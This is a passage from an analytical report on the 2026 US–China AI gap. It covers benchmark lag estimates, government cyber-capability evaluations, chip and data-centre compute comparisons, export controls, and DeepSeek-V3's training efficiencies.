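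Other percentages vary just as much with the method. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study of 447 models from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, found an American lead in March of 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the metric. In 194 comparisons, companies' own test scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, and this gap showed no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories.

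That counts against the idea that Chinese companies are unusually dishonest about their scores. It doesn't rule out tuning to public tests, because a model that has trained on a test will also do well when an outsider runs the same test. Only held-out tests can reveal such tuning, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on those.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's shrinking percentage

Of the percentage estimates of the gap, the one from Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, has fallen fastest. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a gap of 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported that it was about 3 percent by early October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

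The scores behind the October figure come from LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低*, 2026). Here it makes sense to express the gap as a percentage, because a score of zero means the model got nothing right.

At the other end of the scale, where no model can score more than 100, the gap shrinks even if the Chinese model isn't catching up. Suppose its odds of solving a task are always half those of its American rival. When the American model solves 80 percent of the tasks, the Chinese one solves 67 percent, which is 17 percent fewer. When the American model reaches 90 percent, the gap is 9 percent, and at 95 percent it is only 5 percent.

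This effect can't explain the whole fall, so Chinese models probably did catch up a lot on LiveBench. With scores of 83.4 and 81.1, the American model's odds of answering correctly are only 1.17 times the Chinese model's. If the leader had also scored 83.4 at the start of the year, a 15 percent gap would have made its odds about twice as good.

It is less clear whether they caught up in general. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, the highest of any Chinese model, but China Daily notes that Artificial Analysis scored some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot above it. One model that happens to suit one set of tests can move Bloomberg Intelligence's figure. The October figure also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the report, warned that such rankings change.

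### Indices that score whole countries

Composite indices combine model performance with patents, investment, education and much else. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) scored each country on seven dimensions, using scales with fixed endpoints. It then added up the scores, with weights based partly on expert judgement. The United States got 68.1 points out of 100 and China 59.4.

| Dimension | Maximum | United States | China |
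|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Policy and governance accounts for 3.6 points of the 8.7-point gap between the two countries, more than technical performance does. Li and Yin scored the United States highly in this category partly because its federal and state governments had become much more active in AI legislation. David Sacks, who worries that regulation will make the United States lose the race, would presumably lower its score for the same laws.

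Dropping that dimension and giving its ten points to social impact, defined as how widely people accept and use AI, would cut the American lead from 8.7 points to 2.3. China would lead only if the weight of social impact rose from 10 percent to about 31 percent, with the other dimensions kept in proportion. That is a large change, so the ranking is fairly stable, but the size of the lead depends heavily on what the designers consider important. An index like this can't show who has the better models, since technical performance makes up only 15 percent of it.

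### Cyber tests

Tests of one ability avoid the weighting problem. Since 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models attack computer systems. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper found a lag of four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

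The two ends of the July range come from different tests. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a program. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best American models from February, a lag of four months. The second, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

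DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models for cyber attacks even when it was released. So "four to seven months" describes the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek was further behind on long attacks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

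The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which came out a few weeks after GLM-5.2, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, GLM-5.2 24.4 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

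In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

A country can be four to seven months behind and still score less than half as much as the leader if the leader has just made a jump. GLM-5.2 matched American models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest improvements in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI's lag figure doesn't include those improvements, whereas the joint test compared Kimi K3 directly with the newest American models. AISI says its lag figure can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

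The joint test also measured what the models can do, rather than what the public can get them to do. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal using the public versions would see a smaller American advantage and might prefer Kimi K3.

### The measurements in date order

| Date | Measurement | American lead |
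|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI, average lag | 7 months (lowest 4, highest 14) |
| February 2025 | Arena, from Stanford HAI | 5 points (0.4 percent) |
| January to September 2025 | AISI, cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| March 2026 | Arena, from Stanford HAI | 39 points (2.7 percent) |
| April 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 | About 5 months |
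| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 9 percent |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 percent |
| June 2026 | AISI, GLM-5.2 on cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Early October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3 percent |
| Late October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 points |
| Early December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 or 12 points |

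Only rows that use the same measure show a trend, and the trends conflict. The lead shrank on Bloomberg Intelligence's measure and on AISI's, but it grew on Arena between February 2025 and March 2026. The Arena growth is weak evidence against the claim that the gap has closed, because DeepSeek's R1 almost drew level in February 2025, and any comparison that starts from the smallest gap on record will show growth.

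CAISI's data point to a widening gap. In November 2025, CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's trend with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

Epoch AI's long series is probably the best guide, and it shows no lasting trend in either direction. Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months was measured on the day it came out, so the comparable figure is the lowest lag between 2023 and 2025, which was four months. The average of seven months isn't comparable because it covers every day, including the long waits between Chinese releases.

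China lost at least part of its summer gains in the autumn. Kimi K3.1 Pro's deficit on the Artificial Analysis index roughly quadrupled in six weeks. If no other Chinese model has overtaken it since, its 93-day lag on Progress Index v1 had grown to about four and a half months by 5 December. On Epoch AI's index, the lag would be nine months if Kimi K3.1 Pro were no better than Kimi K3, because GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March. Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably better, so nine months is best treated as an upper limit.

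People inside Chinese AI disagree about the gap as widely as the tests do. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it had narrowed to two or three months. When DeepSeek launched V4, it claimed to be three to six months behind (Roy, *DeepSeek says its new V4 models trail OpenAI and Google by months*). Three months later its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said Chinese AI as a whole was six to 18 months behind and blamed a shortage of computing power (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Liang has better information than most outside analysts, but he also wants more chips, which gives him a reason to stress the harm from the shortage.

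### The nine-month forecast

In late November several news outlets reported that the lag could grow to nine months. The number comes from an internal estimate that DeepSeek's researchers made in October, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). They estimated that their own lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is a forecast for one company under a condition that hadn't been met, so it doesn't measure China's present position.

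However, there are already signs of delay. Z.ai did not release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November as planned, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. The release could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it can no longer rent computing power abroad, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes both reports to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

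Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If a company's model is five months behind at release and its next one comes six months later, the company is 11 months behind just before the new release and eight months behind on average. If the next model takes a year, the lag peaks at 17 months and averages 11. Other Chinese companies would release models in the meantime, so the effect on China as a whole would be smaller.

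The lag may also depend on what American companies do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the abilities of Chinese models into two parts. One comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. They ask whether China would catch up if American companies deliberately slowed down. If much of China's progress comes from the United States, an American slowdown would slow China too, and China might not catch up during a six-month pause even if it is six months behind today.

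### Models that companies haven't released

Unreleased models hide part of the gap on both sides. Their effect on the lag is simple to state. If American companies hold a finished model back for u months and Chinese companies for c months, then

true lag = published lag + u − c

Equal delays cancel out. If American companies wait three months and Chinese companies one, a published lag of five months is really seven.

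Nobody outside the companies knows u or c, but the Mythos Preview case gives an idea of how large u can be. Anthropic's employees got some version of Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of almost the same strength, on 9 June 2026. scaling01 thinks safety testing could generally add about a month to the gap, and suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished training their next models.

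Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and GLM-5.5 may be one of several. But they have less reason to wait, since a follower that delays a release risks putting out an outdated model.

### When a constant lag means a growing difference

Suppose the lag really has stayed the same. The difference in what the models can do may still be growing. Researchers often measure ability by the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human. If the horizon doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

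2^(L/D)

With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of seven, the leader's time horizon is 2.2 times the follower's. If the horizon doubles every four months, the pace that scaling01 gives for software engineering, the same lag makes it four times the follower's. When the leader can do a job that takes a person 16 hours, the follower can do one that takes about seven hours in the first case and four hours in the second.

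When progress speeds up this much, the lag has to shrink from 8 months to about 4.5 just to keep the factor at 2.2. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber attacks fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, or from 8 to 5.5 at the midpoints. If the growth of horizons in that field sped up in the same way, the factor rose from 2.2 to 2.6, and the United States pulled further ahead even though the lag shrank.

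On Epoch AI's scale, by contrast, the best models gain a roughly constant number of points each year, so a constant lag in time means a constant gap in points. Neither scale suits every purpose. A model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as useful, and an office whose longest task takes an afternoon gains little from a model that can work for a week. For work that takes people months, such as developing a new AI model, the longer horizon could matter a great deal.

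## Comparing chips, data centres and electricity

Developing a new model takes computing power, and the American lead in computing power is much larger than its lead of a few months in models. Most recent estimates put American computing power at seven to nine times China's. Nobody has an exact count, because companies rarely say how many chips they own and smuggled chips go unreported.

### How to estimate a country's compute

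A simple formula for the compute that a country's companies can use is

C = N × p × u + R

Here N is the number of AI chips in the country, p is the performance of each chip, u is the share of that performance that the owners actually get, and R is the capacity that the country's companies rent abroad. If the country has several kinds of chip, the analyst works out N × p × u for each kind and adds the results.

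Analysts often compare AI chips with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, follows Epoch AI in dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. (8-bit operations use low-precision numbers, which are good enough for much AI work.) On this measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C is equivalent to 0.76 H100s and Nvidia's B300 to about 2.5.

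Data centres deliver less than their chips' peak performance because some racks stand empty and processors sit idle while data arrives from other chips. Good software reduces this idle time, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. If 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, which match 76,000 H100s in peak performance, reached only three quarters of the H100's usual efficiency, they would do the work of 57,000 H100s. Most published counts leave out this difference in efficiency, so they probably overstate China's position.

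R is the hardest term to estimate because cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), Cassia King wrote that the providers apparently don't tell the US government either. King thought rentals could already add more than 60 percent to China's own compute.

Even the chips inside China are hard to count. Official data put the country's total at 788 exaflops in June 2025 (Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). An exaflop is a quintillion operations per second, in this case on 16-bit numbers, and an H100 performs about a thousandth of that, so the official total equals roughly 800,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's analyst counted chips and got about 2.8 million. In a companion piece of the same name, ChinaTalk based its estimate on how much computing China's AI industry needs and got nearly the same number.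 The two analysts didn't share their results until both had finished, though they acknowledge that their errors may happen to cancel out. Part of the difference from the official figure may be due to different dates, and an official survey could easily miss smuggled chips.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

One way around the secrecy is to use the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. This works because almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method for Epoch AI to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, used each unit's type and size to estimate how much heat it could remove, and added up the results for each building.

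The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because it has too few cooling towers for modern AI servers, which need more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary servers. The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

Huawei isn't using all 286 megawatts yet. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the group's directory of data centres, assumes that about 76 percent of the rack space is occupied, which lowers the figure to about 217 megawatts. One of the four buildings had shown no sign of operating by November, and excluding it lowers the figure to 170 megawatts. Images of the other three showed vapour above a cooling tower or coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when a fan is turning.

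Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so the analysts used estimates of Huawei's sales. They assumed that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them, and worked out which models it was selling shortly before each building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. Together, these chips have as much compute as 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

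The 90 percent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has 3 to 12 percent as much capacity. The range is wide because several inputs are indirect. Operators may install more cooling than they need, the occupancy rate describes the whole development zone rather than Huawei's buildings, and the four-month delay is an assumption. Still, the result implies that Horinger has about 11 percent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March, which is a believable share for one of its main sites.

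Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found two data centres, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the largest sites are a poor guide to a country's total compute, because American companies build a larger share of their capacity in giant clusters. Colossus 2 has about 40 percent as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates for all of China, while Horinger has 3 percent. Epoch AI expects a fourth building at Horinger to start operating in late December 2026, bringing the site to 104,000 H100s, and a fifth in February 2028, bringing it to 141,000.

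### Huawei against Nvidia

Horinger runs on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million, and that each will have about a seventh of the performance of an Nvidia chip. Huawei would then produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. In the longer study behind that estimate, Epoch AI put the totals at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of the margins of error, Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent.

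Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, and is slower on this measure than its predecessor, the 910C. TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made many of the 910C's processors. Huawei now depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and probably chose smaller processors for the 950 because a smaller share of them have defects.

Memory limits Huawei even more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. China is only starting to produce its own. Epoch AI estimates that 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Half will use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent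 of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei compares better on other measures. When a model writes an answer, the speed often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. The better version of the Ascend 950 reads memory half as fast as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumes it costs $20,000, half the B300's price, so a buyer would get the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also links many more chips into one system, with 8,192 in its newest design against 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. But distant chips in such a large system share connections, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows them down.

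Chinese companies have had more success running models on these chips than training them. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, training on domestic chips is now feasible, though harder and slower than on Nvidia's.

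### China's electricity

Adamson, Khan and colleagues point out in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that China has several times the generating capacity of the United States. People who expect China to win, including Jensen Huang, often cite this advantage, but China doesn't have enough chips to make full use of it.

The Horinger site needs 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, so a copy of Colossus 2 built from the same chips would need about 2.4 gigawatts. At the same rate, all the AI chips that Huawei will make in 2026 would need between 2 and 3 gigawatts. China can easily supply that much, which is little more than a tenth of the capacity of the Three Gorges Dam.

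Abundant power lets Chinese companies use inefficient chips that would be a serious problem where electricity is scarce. But ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concluded that American data centres are much more cost-efficient, because their better chips outweigh China's cheaper power. China's abundant power would matter more if its companies could buy or make many more chips, because they could run them without waiting for new power stations.

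### Why the ratios differ

Published estimates of the American advantage range from 3.5:1 to more than 25:1, mostly because the analysts compared different things. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict export controls, made two projections in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*. Two more come from Parrack's (2026) *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, which argues that the United States has a large enough lead in compute to slow its AI research for safety. The writer Dan Wang gave another in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Tao took an older one from Epoch AI.

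| What the estimate compares | Source | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Nvidia and Huawei make in 2026 | Somala and Bye | 25 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | Cottier and Bye | 14 to 1 |
| The top five labs on each side | Institute for Progress | 10 to 1 |
| The two countries | Parrack | 9 to 1 |
| The two countries | Institute for Progress | 8 to 1 |
| The two countries | Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 |
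| The two countries in 2025 | Tao | 5 to 1 |
| One leading lab on each side | Parrack | 3.5 to 1 |

The ratio for Nvidia and Huawei is the largest because it covers one year's production by two companies. China also has Nvidia chips it bought in earlier years and chips from Huawei's domestic competitors. Nvidia sells to the whole world, so not all of its output adds to American compute. But the national ratio should rise if production stays this lopsided and China can't import much. The increase from 5 to 1 in 2025 to between 7 and 9 to 1 in 2026 fits this, though the estimates come from different analysts, who may have counted differently.

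Production estimates vary too. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites Institute for Progress figures that put Huawei's 2026 output at only 1 to 2 percent of America's. The high-end estimate for Huawei is the equivalent of 160,000 B300s, or about 400,000 H100s if one B300 equals 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's figure is more than twice as high.

The comparisons between labs depend on how each country divides its chips. If the US leads China in compute by 10 to 1 among the top five labs but 8 to 1 nationally, the top American labs hold a share of their country's compute that is a quarter larger than the share held by the top Chinese labs. Parrack's numbers imply the opposite. The American lab has only 3.5 times the compute of the Chinese one, while the US has nine times as much as China, so the Chinese lab must hold a much larger share of its country's total. Both could be right if one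 or two Chinese companies hold much of the country's compute, or if Parrack's American lab is well below the largest. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

Rented capacity could change all the national ratios. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has eight. If Chinese companies rent 0.6 units from American providers, China can use 1.6 units and 7.4 remain for American customers. The American advantage then falls from 8:1 to less than 5:1.

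A lead in compute also produces a smaller lead in research speed, since researchers can't run every experiment at once. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research perhaps 1.9 times faster, which is close to the square root of 3.5. By the same rule, nine times the compute would make it three times faster.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The American advantage partly reflects US policy. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed its first broad controls on exporting advanced chips, and the means to make them, to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A year later BIS adjusted the performance limits and began to require a licence for sales of controlled chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever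 the chips were delivered. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the licence requirement as a measure against circumvention.

In December 2024 BIS turned to China's own chip industry. It tightened controls on chip-making equipment and added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. New limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also took effect that month, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than ten million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips.

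US policy then changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the earlier limits, but the Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* criticised the decision that week. Three Chinese companies had ordered over 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress. The administration relented that summer, but by October it had approved only limited quantities, according to the institute's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025).

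The next reversal concerned the H200, a much stronger chip. Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to sell H200s to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reported that it would now decide case by case, provided that the seller met conditions such as independent testing in the United States. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also reported a 25 percent tariff and a 50 percent cap on volume. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million would also roughly double China's total computing power as estimated by ChinaTalk.

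Chinese companies may not buy American chips even when the United States allows their sale, because the Chinese government has discouraged them from doing so. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

Smuggling works in the opposite direction and brings in components as well as finished chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will make about 80,000 Ascend 950s with smuggled memory in 2026. It also calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

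### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia chips could legally rent them in other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Tencent had agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s. A B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the contract gave Tencent nearly half as much compute as the Horinger campus.

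For a time, Chinese companies may also have been able to buy chips for their own data centres abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this created an opening for Chinese companies outside China, though it is unclear how many chips they bought. Guidance from BIS (2026), dated 31 May, stated that sellers still needed a licence to supply these companies. It didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and it didn't restrict renting chips.

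The rule of 19 November 2026 covers renting chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s or 300 B300s. Tencent's contract in Japan is about 50 times that limit.

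Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would stop them from buying more American chips, a serious threat to companies that rent chips out. US officials also fear that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will end up in China, so the rule requires licences for those exports too, with an exception for many American buyers.

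The rule is new, so its effect is uncertain. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026), although BIS normally writes such rules itself. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen. Companies can send comments until 19 January, and BIS may still change the threshold or grant licences generously.

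Moonshot forecast in The Business Times that its major releases would take at least twice as long without overseas access. If compute alone set its pace, this would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its compute abroad. Other things also affect the pace, so this is only a rough guess.

### The dispute over whether controls slow China

Supporters of the controls can point to DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Institute for Progress quoted the remark approvingly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls have slowed China substantially, even though US officials repeatedly acted months too late. On this view, the controls can work even if China produces good models, because a company can usually gather enough chips for one training run. The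 shortage does more harm to the industry as a whole by leaving fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers.

Critics reply that the controls give China a reason to make the chips it can no longer buy. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, predicts that Chinese customers will get used to domestic suppliers and that Nvidia could be shut out of the market even if Washington later relaxes the controls. Epoch AI, which expects Huawei to stay far behind, describes how this could happen. As companies move work to Ascend chips, they find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more work. Nvidia improved its own software in much the same way. CSIS argues separately that restrictions may gain time but can't replace investment in research and talent at home.

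Much of the disagreement over export controls is about whether China would give up on making its own chips if it could buy foreign ones freely. If it would, the controls are creating a competitor. The Institute for Progress thinks selling H200s would do little to slow China's efforts, and Chinese policy supports that view. China's leaders wanted self-reliance in technology long before the 2022 controls, and their regulator gave up available computing power when it told companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip. The controls probably still speed up China's efforts, because they guarantee Huawei the business of customers who would otherwise prefer Nvidia.

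The controls are only one cause of the shortage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese start-ups also have less money to spend. But the controls do seem to deprive China of more compute this decade than domestic production can replace. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China begins processing 18 times as many silicon wafers for HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, up to 20 times its 2026 output but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028. The critics' case is stronger for the 2030s, when China may have its own advanced chip-making machines, which would leave the United States with much less to withhold.

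## How Chinese labs stay close with less computing power

The top American labs have up to ten times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. If the compute behind the leading models grows fourfold each year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind based on compute alone. If its actual lag is six months, something other than compute accounts for the other 14. At the lowest estimate of the American advantage, 3.5 to 1, the expected lag is 11 months, which leaves only five to explain. The fourfold growth rate is an assumption, since American labs keep the real figures secret. Faster growth would leave fewer months to explain.

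### How DeepSeek-V3 saved computing power

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia had made the H800 to comply with US export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three main savings.

The largest saving in computing comes from a mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each expert suits the current token. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would need about 18 times as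 many calculations. It would probably also perform better, so the saving compared with a model of equal quality is smaller.

If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier designs penalised uneven loads during training, but too strong a penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, it lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

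The next saving is in memory. As a model writes, it looks back at all the earlier tokens. To avoid repeating old calculations, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer. This store is called the KV cache, and in a long conversation it can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 stores one short list of numbers, c, in place of the full keys and values:

c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

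Here h is the layer's description of the token, k and v are the keys and values, and the three W's are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. V3 also stores a small extra key that records the token's position. The method shrinks the cache by up to 93.3 percent, so the same memory can hold up to 15 times as much text. This makes the model cheaper to run but not much cheaper to train.

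DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Nvidia's chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and the numbers take up half the memory. Rounding errors can build up and ruin the training run, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. DeepSeek says it was the first to show, with V3, that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model.

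### What the $5.6 million figure covers

V3 became famous for its low cost. DeepSeek estimated that cost from the hours its chips had worked, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Learning to be a useful assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
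| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

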